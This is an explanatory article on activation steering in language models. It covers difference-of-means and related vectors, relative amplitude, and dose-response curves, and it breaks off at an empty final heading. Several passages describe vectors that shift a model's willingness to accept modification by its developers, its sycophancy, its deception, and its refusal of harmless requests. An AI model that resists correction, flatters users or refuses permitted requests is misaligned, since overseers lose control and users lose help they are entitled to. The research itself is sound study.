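# Steering language model activations with added vectors: amplitude thresholds, the trade-off with fluency, and why small models resist

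## What does it mean to steer a language model by adding a vector?

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves by altering its internal state while it runs. An experimenter finds a vector (a list of numbers) that corresponds to some trait, such as anger or a tendency to refuse requests, multiplies it by a chosen number, and adds the result to the numbers the model is computing. The model's weights don't change. Researchers use the technique to control models and to test ideas about what a model's internal states represent. The size of the addition matters because a small one often has no visible effect and a large one ruins the text.

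### The parts of the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019, treats "weddings" with a space in front as one token but splits a capitalised "Weddings" into three: W, edd, ings. The model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, a program picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

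Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector and pass it through a stack of layers. GPT-2-XL, used in much of the early work on steering, has 48 layers and represents each token with 1,600 numbers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives. The running total for each token is called the residual stream. Within a layer, a step called attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones, and a second step processes each token on its own. Since each layer adds its update to the residual stream, an experimenter can add a vector there too, and the later layers will process it along with the rest.

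After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. If there were only two candidates, with logits of 2 and 1, they would get 73% and 27%. Logits of 12 and 11 would give the same split, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

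Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Greedy decoding can therefore hide an effect of steering that sampling would show. If steering raises one token's probability from 10% to 40% while another stays at 60%, sampling picks the first token more often, but greedy decoding still picks the second.

A base model, such as GPT-2-XL, has learned only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model has had further training to follow requests and hold a conversation. Llama 2 Chat is Meta's instruction-tuned version of its Llama 2 base model.

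### The operation

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the basic operation in one line:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector, and α is the coefficient. A positive α pushes towards the trait and a negative one pushes away from it. The size of the push depends on both α and the length of v, so 2 times a long vector can move the stream further than 10 times a short one.

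The usual explanation for why adding a vector can steer a model is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model encodes many high-level concepts as directions in the space of its activations. If there is a direction for "loving as opposed to hateful", then moving the residual stream along it should make the later layers behave as though the text so far had been more loving.

### Activation Addition

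Earlier researchers had found steering vectors by numerical optimisation, running a new search for each one. *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) showed that a subtraction could be enough to find one.

1. Write two prompts that differ in the trait, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad the shorter one with spaces until both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the residual stream at one layer, token by token.
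3. Subtract the second record from the first.
4. Multiply the difference by a coefficient, typically between 3 and 15 in absolute value.
5. Run the model on the user's prompt, add the scaled difference at the same layer, starting from the first token, and let the remaining layers finish.

Turner and colleagues illustrate the arithmetic with an imaginary model that has a single number per token. At layer 6, the word "I" in "I love dogs" has the value 20, and "wedding" has the value 36. With a blank second prompt and a coefficient of 1, layer 6 receives 56 instead of 20, and the later layers compute from that value. The vector is added only at as many positions as the steering prompts have tokens, usually the first few, and it affects the rest of the text through attention.

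With the Love-minus-Hate vector added, GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". When Turner and colleagues subtracted a blank prompt instead of "Hate", the continuation stayed hostile, which they take as a reason to subtract an opposite. This is weak evidence, because they ran the failed example at layer 10 and report elsewhere that the Love vector works best at layer 6. The sample texts also show the method at its best, since they chose the most compelling of three attempts for each one.

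For each of the model's 48 layers, the researchers added a vector built from "weddings" and a blank, with a coefficient of 1, and generated 200 continuations of "I went up to my friend and said". They then counted how many contained a wedding word. About 2% of unsteered continuations did, compared with more than 90% when the vector was added at the most effective layer.

Turner and colleagues conclude that middle layers work best, in line with earlier work, but their results fit "middle" only loosely. The wedding effect was already present at the first layer, peaked at layer 6 of 48 and then declined, while a vector for conspiracy theories worked better at layer 23. They suggest that more abstract traits are better steered at later layers, though they tested too few vectors to establish this.

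For the topic of weddings, at least, adding a steering vector has a different effect from putting the word "weddings" in the prompt. One test compared the two using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so higher is worse. The steering vector cut perplexity on wedding-related web text to 0.875 of its normal value and left it almost unchanged on unrelated text, at 0.994. Putting the word in front of each sentence helped about as much on wedding text (0.890) but made unrelated text harder to predict (1.132).

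The method carried over only partly to other models. On Llama-1-13B, a later and larger model, many of the same vectors worked, but the ones for anger, for avoiding talk of harm, and for getting the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome failed.

### Other ways to find the vector

A single pair of prompts differs in many ways besides the intended one, so *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averages over hundreds of pairs to make the accidental differences cancel out. Later papers usually cite it under Rimsky, the first author's name on the conference version. The two prompts in a pair share a multiple-choice question but end in different answer letters, one for the behaviour (agreeing to let developers modify the model, say) and the other for its opposite. The vector is the mean difference in the residual stream at the answer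 letter. During generation, the method adds this vector at every position after the user's prompt.

On Llama 2 13B Chat, the average probability of the answer that accepts such modification was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with a multiplier of +1 and 0.45 with −1. The average for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, changed little, from 0.63 without steering to 0.60 with +1 and 0.56 with −1. Panickssery and colleagues also applied vectors from the Llama 2 base model to the chat model, where they worked well between layers 10 and 15, so the further training had left these directions largely in place.

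Contrastive Activation Addition is one version of the difference-of-means method, in which the experimenter subtracts the mean activation on examples without a trait from the mean on examples with it. The examples needn't come in matched pairs, and the trait needn't have an opposite. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) subtract the mean over general text, which suits a trait like "fantasy fiction" that has no obvious opposite. They explain that some subtraction is necessary because a model's activations share a large common offset from zero. An average over fantasy stories is therefore mostly offset, with only a small part specific to fantasy. The five tokens closest to the raw average were identical for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, beginning with "unthinkable" and "enormous". After subtraction, the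 fantasy list began with "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical".

The vector v can also come from a linear probe or a sparse autoencoder. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to tell activations with the trait from those without it, and the experimenter uses its weights as v. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. The experimenter uses the dictionary entry whose label matches the trait. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) combines several such entries, in the expectation that the resulting direction will include fewer unrelated attributes than a difference of means would.

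*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on 500 concepts in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. It scored each method on how well it detects a concept in text (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) and how well it steers the model (from 0 to 2).

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
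| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The probe detects concepts as well as the difference of means does, but steers less than half as well, probably because a classifier can use any difference that separates the examples, including differences that later layers don't use. Sparse autoencoders perform poorly partly because of their labels. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used human-tagged text to choose and label the dictionary entries, and tuned the strength for each entry separately. Their method came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but still scored below plain prompting.

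### What the experimenter has to choose

Two experiments that both report "steering with α = 5" can add the vector at different tokens and different layers. Turner and colleagues add it at the first few tokens, Panickssery and colleagues at every token after the prompt, and Jorgensen and colleagues at the final token only. The effect of a given coefficient also depends on the layer. Panickssery and colleagues found the strongest effects around layer 13 in the 7B model and at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model, but they tested every layer with the same multiplier, and they note that other layers might have done better with different multipliers.

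The simplest choice in steering is whether to add or subtract the vector. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) uses a vector that separates cases where a model went on to call a tool from cases where it didn't. It adds the vector to inject the decision to call a tool and subtracts it to suppress that decision, at coefficients of 4, 8 and 12.

A steering vector also depends on which text, and which token in it, supplies the activations. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied only this choice across three instruction-tuned models. Reading activations from the last token of a prompt that asks for the behaviour, before the model answers, gave an average success rate of 0.476, compared with 0.198 for averaging activations over answers that display the behaviour. Their explanation is that a useful vector captures what the model is about to do, and that a record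 of what it has already written is less effective for steering. This makes coefficients harder to compare across papers, because a vector from a bad source may need a large coefficient for reasons unrelated to the model.

### The random-vector control

Suppose an experimenter adds a long vector labelled "anger" and the model starts to rant. The direction may encode anger, or any vector of that length may cause ranting. To find out which, the experimenter adds a random vector of exactly the same length. If the rant depends on the direction, the random vector shouldn't produce it. The lengths have to match because otherwise a difference in output could be due to length rather than direction.

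Turner and colleagues ran this check on GPT-2-XL, using random vectors scaled to the length of their Anger-minus-Calm vector. A random vector matched to the anger vector at coefficient 1 made little visible difference to the text. One matched at coefficient 10, the setting they used to produce angry text, changed the output noticeably but left it about as coherent as before. They judged this informally, by reading the outputs without scoring them for anger.

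They measured how far each vector moved the model's next-token probabilities overall, and the random vector moved them more than the anger vector did. The control shows that the particular effect depends on direction, but it doesn't establish how much general disturbance comes with that effect. Some meaningless directions are also more harmful than others. A vector built from a string of keyboard mash, rescaled to about the length of the anger vector at coefficient 1, disrupted generation.

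### What steering can damage

Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model. Steering can damage fluency, coherence or capability, and a model can lose one of these while keeping the others.

Fluency is whether the output reads as normal language. It is commonly measured by perplexity, which is higher when a second, unsteered model finds the text harder to predict. In a 2024 revision of their paper, Turner and colleagues steered Meta's OPT model from negative towards positive film reviews. The success rate rose from 0.445 to 0.564, but perplexity also rose, from 9.4 to 21. Low perplexity doesn't guarantee fluency, because a phrase repeated in a loop is very easy to predict.

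Coherence is whether the text makes sense as a whole and follows from what came before. An example from Turner and colleagues shows that text can be fluent without being coherent. They steered GPT-2-XL away from talk of people getting hurt and gave it a story in which a rock flies towards a child who can't get out of the way. The model continued that the rock "was never talked about", which is grammatical but makes no sense in the story.

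Perplexity can miss such a failure, so researchers ask another language model to judge the output. In AxBench, the judge gives separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. Wu and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. Ye and colleagues use a stricter yes-or-no rule that counts an output as a success only if it shows the target behaviour and stays readable.

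Benchmarks with known answers test capability, meaning whether the model can still do the tasks it could do before steering. Turner and colleagues used nearly 30,000 fill-in-the-blank sentences about general knowledge and found that the wedding vector had a negligible effect. Panickssery and colleagues used MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, reduced to two options per question. Without steering, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63. When they added or subtracted vectors for seven behaviours at a multiplier of 1, the average ranged from 0.57 to 0.65, and they report no significant effect. But guessing between two options would give 0.5, so the unsteered model was only 0.13 above chance, and subtracting the hallucination vector reduced that margin by 0.06.

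## How is the size of a push measured, and when can two sizes be compared?

Papers on steering usually report the coefficient α, but how far the residual stream moves also depends on the length of v. Two other quantities take that length into account:

- The amplitude is the length of what the experimenter actually adds, which is |α| times the length of v. (A vector's length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.)
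- The relative amplitude, η, is the amplitude divided by the typical length of the unsteered residual stream at that layer.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, writes relative amplitude as

η = |α| · m / r

where m is the length of the steering vector and r is the mean length of the residual stream at the chosen layer. Raj estimates r by running the unsteered model on a set of calibration examples. The study steers seven behaviours whose vectors differ in length, so Raj first rescales them all to their average length at that layer and uses the average as m. A given α then produces the same amplitude for sycophancy as for refusal.

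### A worked example

A vector of length 5 with a coefficient of 4 gives an amplitude of 20. Adding it gives an η of 0.2 where the stream has length 100, but 0.05 where the stream has length 400.

Relative amplitude can also be expressed as an angle. If the push is perpendicular to the stream, the two form the short sides of a right-angled triangle, and the stream turns by the angle whose tangent is η, which is 11.3° for an η of 0.2 and 2.9° for 0.05. These pushes hardly change the stream's length, increasing it by 2% and 0.1% respectively. A push as long as the stream (η = 1) turns it by 45° and makes it 41% longer.

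Assuming that the push is perpendicular to the stream is a reasonable default, since two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. But if the text already shows the trait, the push may point partly along the stream and turn it less. A push at 60° to the stream with an η of 0.2 turns it by about 9°.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, set the angle directly. They choose a target cosine, from 0.1 to 0.7, for the angle between the steered stream and the steering vector. If the stream starts perpendicular to the vector, reaching a cosine of γ takes an η of γ/√(1 − γ²). A target of 0.1 needs an η of about 0.1, and a target of 0.7 needs 0.98, a push almost as long as the stream.

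### Why the stream grows, and why its direction matters more than its length

Each layer adds its update to the stream, so the stream tends to get longer with depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) derives the growth by assuming that every update has length 1 and an independent random direction. The updates are then perpendicular on average, so their squared lengths add, and the expected squared length of the stream after L layers is L. Its length is therefore about √L, which is 5 after 25 layers and 10 after 100.

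Real streams can grow faster than this. A late layer has to produce a longer update to have the same influence as an early one, which lengthens the stream further. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) adds that updates pointing partly along the existing stream also lengthen it. Even so, late updates often don't grow as fast as the stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured the ratio of each layer's update length to the stream's length in Llama 3.1 70B, and found that it dropped sharply near the middle of the network. Later layers, except the last few, changed the stream much less.

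A longer stream dilutes a steering vector because of normalisation. In the common "pre-norm" design, a normalisation step rescales each token's vector to a standard size before attention and again before the token-by-token step that follows it. Multiplying the vector by four beforehand makes practically no difference to the result. If the directions match, a push of 20 on a stream of length 100 therefore gives the next layer the same input as a push of 80 on a stream of length 400. A push of 20 on the longer stream changes that input much less. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) concludes more generally that these models' computations depend far more on the stream's direction than on its scale.

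Taimeskhanov and colleagues trace the push's effect through the rest of the network. The final stream equals h + αv + R(α), where R(α) is the sum of all the later layers' updates, which depend on the push. The added vector is still there at the last layer, where the model normalises the stream once more before computing the logits. But if the stream's length has grown from 100 to 400 by then, a push of length 20 is only 5% of it, so any larger effect has to come through R(α).

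Aparin and Gaintseva tested whether concepts, too, depend mainly on direction. In seven models, they trained linear probes to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from the full activation, from the activation rescaled to length 1, and from the length alone. Rescaling barely changed the probes' accuracy, while probes given only the length performed near chance. Length still affected how fluent the text remained under strong steering.

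### How raw coefficients mislead

The coefficient needed for a given effect depends heavily on how the experimenter made the vector. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, steered three small models towards 150 concepts, such as using emojis or answering like a teacher, to build the ASTEER dataset. On Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2-2B, vectors from linear probes needed coefficients about 20 times larger than difference-of-means vectors did for a comparable effect. On Llama-3.2-3B, probe vectors needed coefficients less than a twentieth of those needed on the other two models.

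The difference in these numbers more likely comes from the length of the probe's weights than from Llama being more than 20 times easier to steer with a probe. A probe multiplies its weights by the activations to get a score, so short weights are enough when activations are large. A difference of means, by contrast, gets longer as activations grow. Fan and colleagues use the probe's weights at whatever length training gives them, so the coefficient has to compensate for that length.

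Two difference-of-means vectors for the same trait can also differ in length. Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, built vectors for refusal from several datasets and rescaled each to length 1. They then looked for the smallest push that would make a model refuse a harmless request, using 100 safe prompts from XSTest, a benchmark of requests that merely sound dangerous. To show what the rescaling had changed, they converted each result back into a coefficient for the original vector:

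c = αs / ‖v‖

Here α is the nominal dose, ‖v‖ is the original vector's length, and s adjusts for the layer. The dose scale was set at an earlier layer, so s is the ratio of typical activation lengths at the two layers (1.360 for Tülu-3-8B and 1.140 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct).

| Model | Source of the vector | Length of the vector | Nominal dose | Amplitude | Coefficient c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
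| Tülu-3-8B | CoCoNot, left-out examples | 5.918 | 3 | 4.08 | 0.689 |
| Tülu-3-8B | Do-Not-Answer | 2.829 | 3 | 4.08 | 1.442 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | CoCoNot, left-out examples | 5.257 | 5 | 5.70 | 1.084 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Do-Not-Answer | 2.750 | 5 | 5.70 | 2.072 |

Within each model, the median prompt changed to a refusal at the same amplitude for both vectors, though the ties may not be exact because the researchers tested doses in steps. In raw coefficients, the CoCoNot vector looks about twice as efficient, but Bodin and colleagues warn that longer vectors would look better on this measure because of their length, not their direction. Comparing the models would require dividing each amplitude, 4.08 and 5.70, by the length of that model's stream, so the table doesn't show that Llama is harder to steer than Tülu.

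Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) audited 17 models in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* and found that a raw difference-of-means vector, added with a coefficient of 1, was between 0.12 and 0.27 of the stream's length across sizes of Qwen3. The fraction didn't rise or fall steadily with model size. Holding the coefficient at 1 therefore gives some of these models more than twice the relative push of others, which can distort any comparison of large and small models.

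The same problem affects comparisons between layers. Turner and colleagues kept the coefficient at 1 when they compared layers with their wedding vector, but they read a new vector at each layer, so both m and r could change between layers. The peak at layer 6 may show where the model is most responsive to the topic, or it may partly reflect a large m/r at that layer.

### What relative amplitude leaves out

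The mean length r hides differences between tokens. Suppose r is 100, but one token's stream has length 50 and another's has length 200. A push of 20 turns the first by 21.8° and the second by 5.7°. Aparin and Gaintseva found that the first token of a prompt has an unusual length in Llama and Qwen models, so r depends on whether the average includes it. Lengths varied most in Gemma, which they attributed to its different placement of normalisation layers.

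*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) avoids the average by scaling each push to the token that receives it:

h ← h + α‖h‖v̂

where v̂ is the steering vector rescaled to length 1. With this rule, α is itself the relative amplitude, token by token, and the experiments use values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on all three models. Methods that rotate the stream by a set angle have no directly comparable coefficient.

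*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of fear-related steering in a model that handles images and text, objects to using the length of the stream as a unit. At the layers it steers, the stream has a mean length of 244 to 391, while the steering vectors have lengths of 33 to 59. A push of one full stream length would be about seven times the size of any contrast in the data and would take the model far outside the states that occurred in training. This is a good reason not to start at η = 1, but not a reason to avoid measuring η. Adding one of these vectors once gives an η of about 0.14, within the range that Wu, Zhao and Chen found for Qwen3. For an unscaled difference-of-means vector, a coefficient of 1 moves the stream by the full average difference between examples with and without the trait, while η measures the size of that move relative to the length of the stream.

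Pushes with the same relative amplitude can have different effects. Raj set α = 0.20 · r/m to keep η at 0.20 at seven depths in four models, and measured how much steering one behaviour changed another. The average change was about 0.036 on a probability scale 42% of the way through the network, but 0.006 to 0.016 at the other depths.

*Look Before You Steer* (2026) provides a second case. Its push for a given coefficient is proportional to the stream's length, which was about 75 at layer 22 of a 2-billion-parameter model and 188 at layer 24. Steering at layer 24 made the output incoherent, which the paper attributes to a push 2.5 times stronger. But the stream was also 2.5 times longer, so the relative amplitude was the same at both layers. Layer 24's closeness to the output may be the better explanation, since it lies 92% of the way through the network.

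Wu, Zhao and Chen say that relative amplitude makes pushes more comparable but doesn't guarantee an equal functional dose. One way to get closer is to measure the disturbance at the model's output. For one control, Raj scaled random vectors until their effect on next-token probabilities, measured on 48 unrelated prompts, was within 10% of the steering vector's. Unlike η, this method accounts for how sensitive the model is to a direction at a given layer, but the result depends on the choice of prompts.

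### The rest of the dose

So far, the size of a push has meant its size at one token and one layer, but the total dose also depends on how many tokens receive it. Raj steers every token from the start of the answer, Bodin and colleagues also steer the last token of the prompt, and Turner and colleagues steer only the first few tokens. These interventions would differ even with the same η at each steered token. A push that is harmless in a multiple-choice test, where the answer may depend on a single steered position, may be too strong in a reply of 256 tokens, the longest that Bodin and colleagues allow, because the experimenter adds the vector again at every step.

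Steering at several layers also increases the total push, because the additions accumulate in the residual stream. Suppose an experimenter adds the same vector at ten successive layers, with an amplitude of 20 each time, to a stream of length 400. Ignoring how the layers respond, the additions total 200, or 50% of the stream's length, compared with 5% for a single addition. If the ten layers use mutually perpendicular vectors instead, the total is about 63, or 16%.

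### What a paper needs to report

For a reader to compare a threshold with one from another paper, both need to give:

- the coefficient, the length of the vector, and any rescaling of it;
- the mean length of the unsteered stream at the steered layer, with the text and tokens that went into the average;
- the layer or layers, and how many the model has;
- the tokens that receive the push, and whether it continues throughout generation;
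- the test that defines the threshold, including the length of the answer, the decoding method and the spacing of the coefficients tried.

If the paper names an openly available model but omits the stream's length, a reader can run the model and measure it. The vector's length is harder to recover because it depends on the examples and method used to make the vector. Without the vector or full instructions for making it, a reader can't convert a raw coefficient into a relative amplitude.

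## How does the effect grow as the push gets larger?

A dose-response curve plots the behavioural effect of steering against the coefficient or amplitude. Most published curves average over many prompts, and an average can be smooth even when the behaviour changes abruptly on each prompt. If 100 prompts each switched to the target behaviour at a different coefficient, the average would climb gradually.

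Some of these average curves rise and level off, while others rise and then fall. Much of the difference comes from what experimenters count as success.

### A model simple enough to solve

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive the shape of the curve for a much simplified language model. Each token in its vocabulary belongs to exactly one concept, such as lowercase, uppercase or Greek letters. Each context (the text so far) contains tokens from only one concept, though the next token can come from another. The model stores one vector per context and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits. It has no normalisation and no later layers that could change the effect of the push.

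The derivation rests on two assumptions:

- A token has one probability in all contexts of its own concept and a lower one in all other contexts.
- The model has learned these probabilities exactly.

The steering vector is a difference of means between "positive" contexts, which belong to the target concept, and "negative" contexts, which don't. The key quantity for each token z is its log-odds, M(z), which is the token's average log-probability in the positive contexts minus its average log-probability in the negative ones. M is above zero for tokens in the target concept and zero or below for all others.

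Because the logits depend linearly on the stored vector, adding αv raises each token's logit by αM(z), apart from a constant that is the same for every token and so has no effect on the softmax. The steered probability is therefore proportional to

p(z) · e^(αM(z))

where p(z) is the probability without steering.

### Three tokens, worked through

Suppose the vocabulary is "sad", "happy" and "ecstatic", and the target concept is joy. In a gloomy context their probabilities are 90%, 9% and 1%, and in a joyful one 30%, 50% and 20%. M is the logarithm of the ratio between the two: −1.10 for "sad", 1.71 for "happy" and 3.00 for "ecstatic". Steering from the gloomy context gives these results:

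| α | "sad" | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Both joy words | Average M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.02% | 0.6% | −1.08 |
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% | −0.80 |
| 0.5 | 66.9% | 27.3% | 5.8% | 33.1% | −0.09 |
| 1 | 30.0% | 50.0% | 20.0% | 70.0% | 1.13 |
| 1.5 | 7.7% | 52.5% | 39.8% | 92.3% | 2.01 |
| 2 | 1.5% | 40.4% | 58.2% | 98.5% | 2.42 |
| 3 | 0.03% | 16.2% | 83.8% | 99.97% | 2.79 |

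A coefficient of 1 reproduces the joyful context exactly, because the vector is the full difference between the two contexts. Larger coefficients extrapolate beyond anything in the training data.

"Happy" rises to about 54% near α = 1.3 and then declines, although it is a joy word. The reason is that the tokens compete for a fixed total. A token's probability changes at the rate

p(z) × (M(z) − average M)

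where p(z) is now its current probability and the average weights each token's M by its current probability. A token therefore gains as long as its M is above the average. But steering moves probability towards tokens with high M, so the average keeps rising. Once it passes 1.71, "happy" starts to lose ground to "ecstatic". Only tokens with the highest M rise throughout, and only those with the lowest M fall throughout.

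This also explains why off-target tokens peak earlier than target tokens. Suppose the vocabulary also contained a rare word that is equally likely in gloomy and joyful contexts, so that its M is 0. Its probability would rise at first because "sad" is losing probability, and would peak near α = 0.54, where the average M passes zero, at about 29% above its starting value. Every target token has a positive M, so it must peak later.

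### Why the concept's total follows an S-shaped curve

The two joy words together never lose probability as α grows, because what one loses the other more than makes up. Their total climbs slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that the total probability F of any concept changes at the rate

F × (1 − F) × (average M inside the concept − average M outside it)

The product F(1 − F) is small when F is near 0 or 1 and largest at F = 1/2. If the gap between the two averages were constant, the curve would be an exact sigmoid, the standard S shape.

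The gap varies with α, so the theorem gives a sigmoid with a stretched horizontal axis. Any smooth rising curve between 0 and 1 has this form, so the theorem is useful because it also limits the stretching. For the target concept, the gap is always positive and can't exceed the difference between the largest and smallest M. In the example, it grows only from 2.9 at α = 0 to 3.9 at α = 3.

A lower starting probability also shifts the curve toward larger coefficients. The joy words reach 50% at a coefficient of about 0.7 if they start at 10%, but at about 1.5 if they start at 1%. The same vector therefore needs different coefficients on different prompts, even though the maximum is the same.

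The probability of other concepts falls at large coefficients unless they contain a token with the highest M. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write in one passage that it falls back to its unsteered value, but according to their formula it falls to zero.

### The check on eleven models

The eleven test models range from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B, and include three sizes of GPT-2, two of Gemma 3, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The researchers steered them towards 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics.

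To test the token-level prediction, researchers tracked the eight tokens most probable at α = 200. Most rose and then fell, while a few rose throughout, as the theory predicts. Because these tokens were chosen for their high probability under strong steering, the test gives little information about off-target tokens that peak early. In real models, the tokens that eventually dominated generally weren't those with the highest M, except when the researchers steered the last layer.

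For the concept-level prediction, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at each coefficient and asked another model, Gemma 3 12B, whether the concept was present. The curves were mostly sigmoidal, but there were several kinds of exception:

- Steering at early layers gave erratic curves.
- Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models.
- Harder concepts such as lying gave less clean curves than joy did.
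- At some layers and coefficients, punctuation became the most probable next token and displaced words related to the concept.

Some curves also rose, dipped and rose again because of scoring errors by the judge. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, moderate coefficients produced words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge scored as evil. A stricter judge prompt with counterexamples removed most of the false early rise.

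Sampling can distort the lower end of the curve too. If steering raises a word's probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a few hundred completions will probably not contain the word either way. The measured curve then looks flat even though the probability has grown a hundredfold.

### When success also requires coherent text

The judge in these experiments was told to accept any word linked to the concept, even in nonsensical text. A page of repeated "ecstatic" would count as joy. With a stricter test, the curve turns down at high coefficients.

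ASTEER, the dataset from Fan and colleagues, shows this on a large scale. Its 1.42 million generations, from three small models, cover 50 prompts for each of the 150 concepts, with 45 coefficients for difference-of-means vectors and 18 for probe vectors. A judge model, GPT-5-nano, put each response into one of three classes:

- An under-steered response makes sense but lacks the concept.
- A successful response shows the concept and still answers the prompt.
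- An over-steered response is incoherent or no longer answers the prompt.

When a model is steered toward emojis and asked "What is machine learning?", a normal answer without emojis is labeled under-steered, and a long string of emojis is labeled over-steered. On a sample of 600 responses, the labels agreed well with human annotators' labels (Cohen's kappa was 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

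As the coefficient grew, the under-steered share fell steadily and the over-steered share rose steadily in every model. The successful share, which is the remainder, rose and then fell. This is compatible with the sigmoid for the concept's presence, because a successful response must also be coherent. Suppose that four increasing coefficients produce the concept in 10%, 50%, 90% and 99% of responses, and that 99%, 90%, 40% and 5% of responses are coherent. If the two are independent, the success rates are about 10%, 45%, 36% and 5%.

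*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found in one experiment on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct that the concept score tended to rise with the coefficient, while instruction following and fluency dropped beyond a certain point. The harmonic mean of the three scores therefore peaked at moderate coefficients. This pattern was clearest for broad concepts, and the gains were smaller and less consistent for finely specified ones.

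Overall success rates in ASTEER were low, ranging from 10.7% for probe vectors on Qwen3-1.7B to 23.2% for probe vectors on Gemma-2-2B. This is partly because Fan and colleagues excluded prompts where the model already showed the concept without steering, and deliberately kept some targets that look nearly impossible, such as "exactly 3 bullet points". Steering toward formatting and other surface features succeeded in only 7% to 15% of cases, compared with 13% to 30% for tone, personas and topics.

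Averaging across concepts lowers the curve further because they respond at different coefficients. Some went from under-steered to over-steered within a small range, while others could be steered successfully over a wide one. If steering worked on every prompt for each of ten concepts, but only in ranges that didn't overlap, the average success rate would never exceed 10%. The height of an average curve is therefore a poor guide to how well steering can work when the coefficient is tuned to one concept.

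### When the trait itself declines

Trait scores can follow an inverted U even when the scoring doesn't require coherence. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, personas such as a pirate, deception, and punctuation habits. They added the vectors at layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored the trait, coherence and relevance from 0 to 100 in separate calls, so incoherence didn't directly reduce the trait score. The trait score still peaked at a low to moderate coefficient and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell steadily towards zero.

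This is probably because most of these traits can only be expressed in coherent sentences. A judge can find an evil word in incoherent text, but can't find much manipulation or conscientiousness there. The minority of behaviours that gained from stronger steering fit this explanation, since they were mostly matters of formatting and style.

The study gives better evidence for the shape of the curve than for which behaviours respond best. In the sweep over coefficients, personas and style cues reached the highest peaks. In a later comparison with prompting, however, personality traits averaged 90.8 and personas only 67.1.

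A rising curve can also result from leaving failed outputs out of the average. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) tested whether steering could replace text prompts meant to induce gratitude or a sense of lacking control in simulated people. As steering strength increased, so did its effect on answers to a question that checks for the induced state. For gratitude, steering had a weaker effect than the text prompt at the lowest strength and a stronger one at the highest. But at the highest strength, the program could read only 72% of the answers for gratitude and 77% for lack of control, and the curve includes only those answers. Counting the unreadable answers as failures could flatten the top of the curve or turn it down.

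### More training examples move the best coefficient

Bas and Novak also varied the number of contrasting examples used to build each vector. The trait score peaked at a low coefficient when they used few examples, but with more examples it kept growing to higher coefficients, and quality also collapsed at a higher coefficient. They plot this result only for the vegan persona, so it may not hold as clearly elsewhere.

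Their explanation is that averaging over more examples removes noise and leaves a vector that can be used with a larger coefficient. They also report that the difference between positive and negative activations got smaller as the sample grew, which affects the amplitude at a given coefficient. Suppose a vector from 10 examples has a useful part of length 3 and a perpendicular, accidental part of length 4, for a total length of 5. With 100 examples, random error shrinks by a factor of √10, so the accidental part has a length of about 1.3 and the whole vector about 3.3.

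At a coefficient of 5, both vectors push by 15 in the useful direction, but the total amplitude is 25 for the first and 16 for the second. If damage depends on total amplitude, the second, cleaner vector can take a coefficient about 50% higher before doing the same harm, so a higher best coefficient needn't mean a higher best amplitude. An experimenter would have to plot the same curves against amplitude to see whether the best amplitude also differs.

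### Three shapes in a larger model

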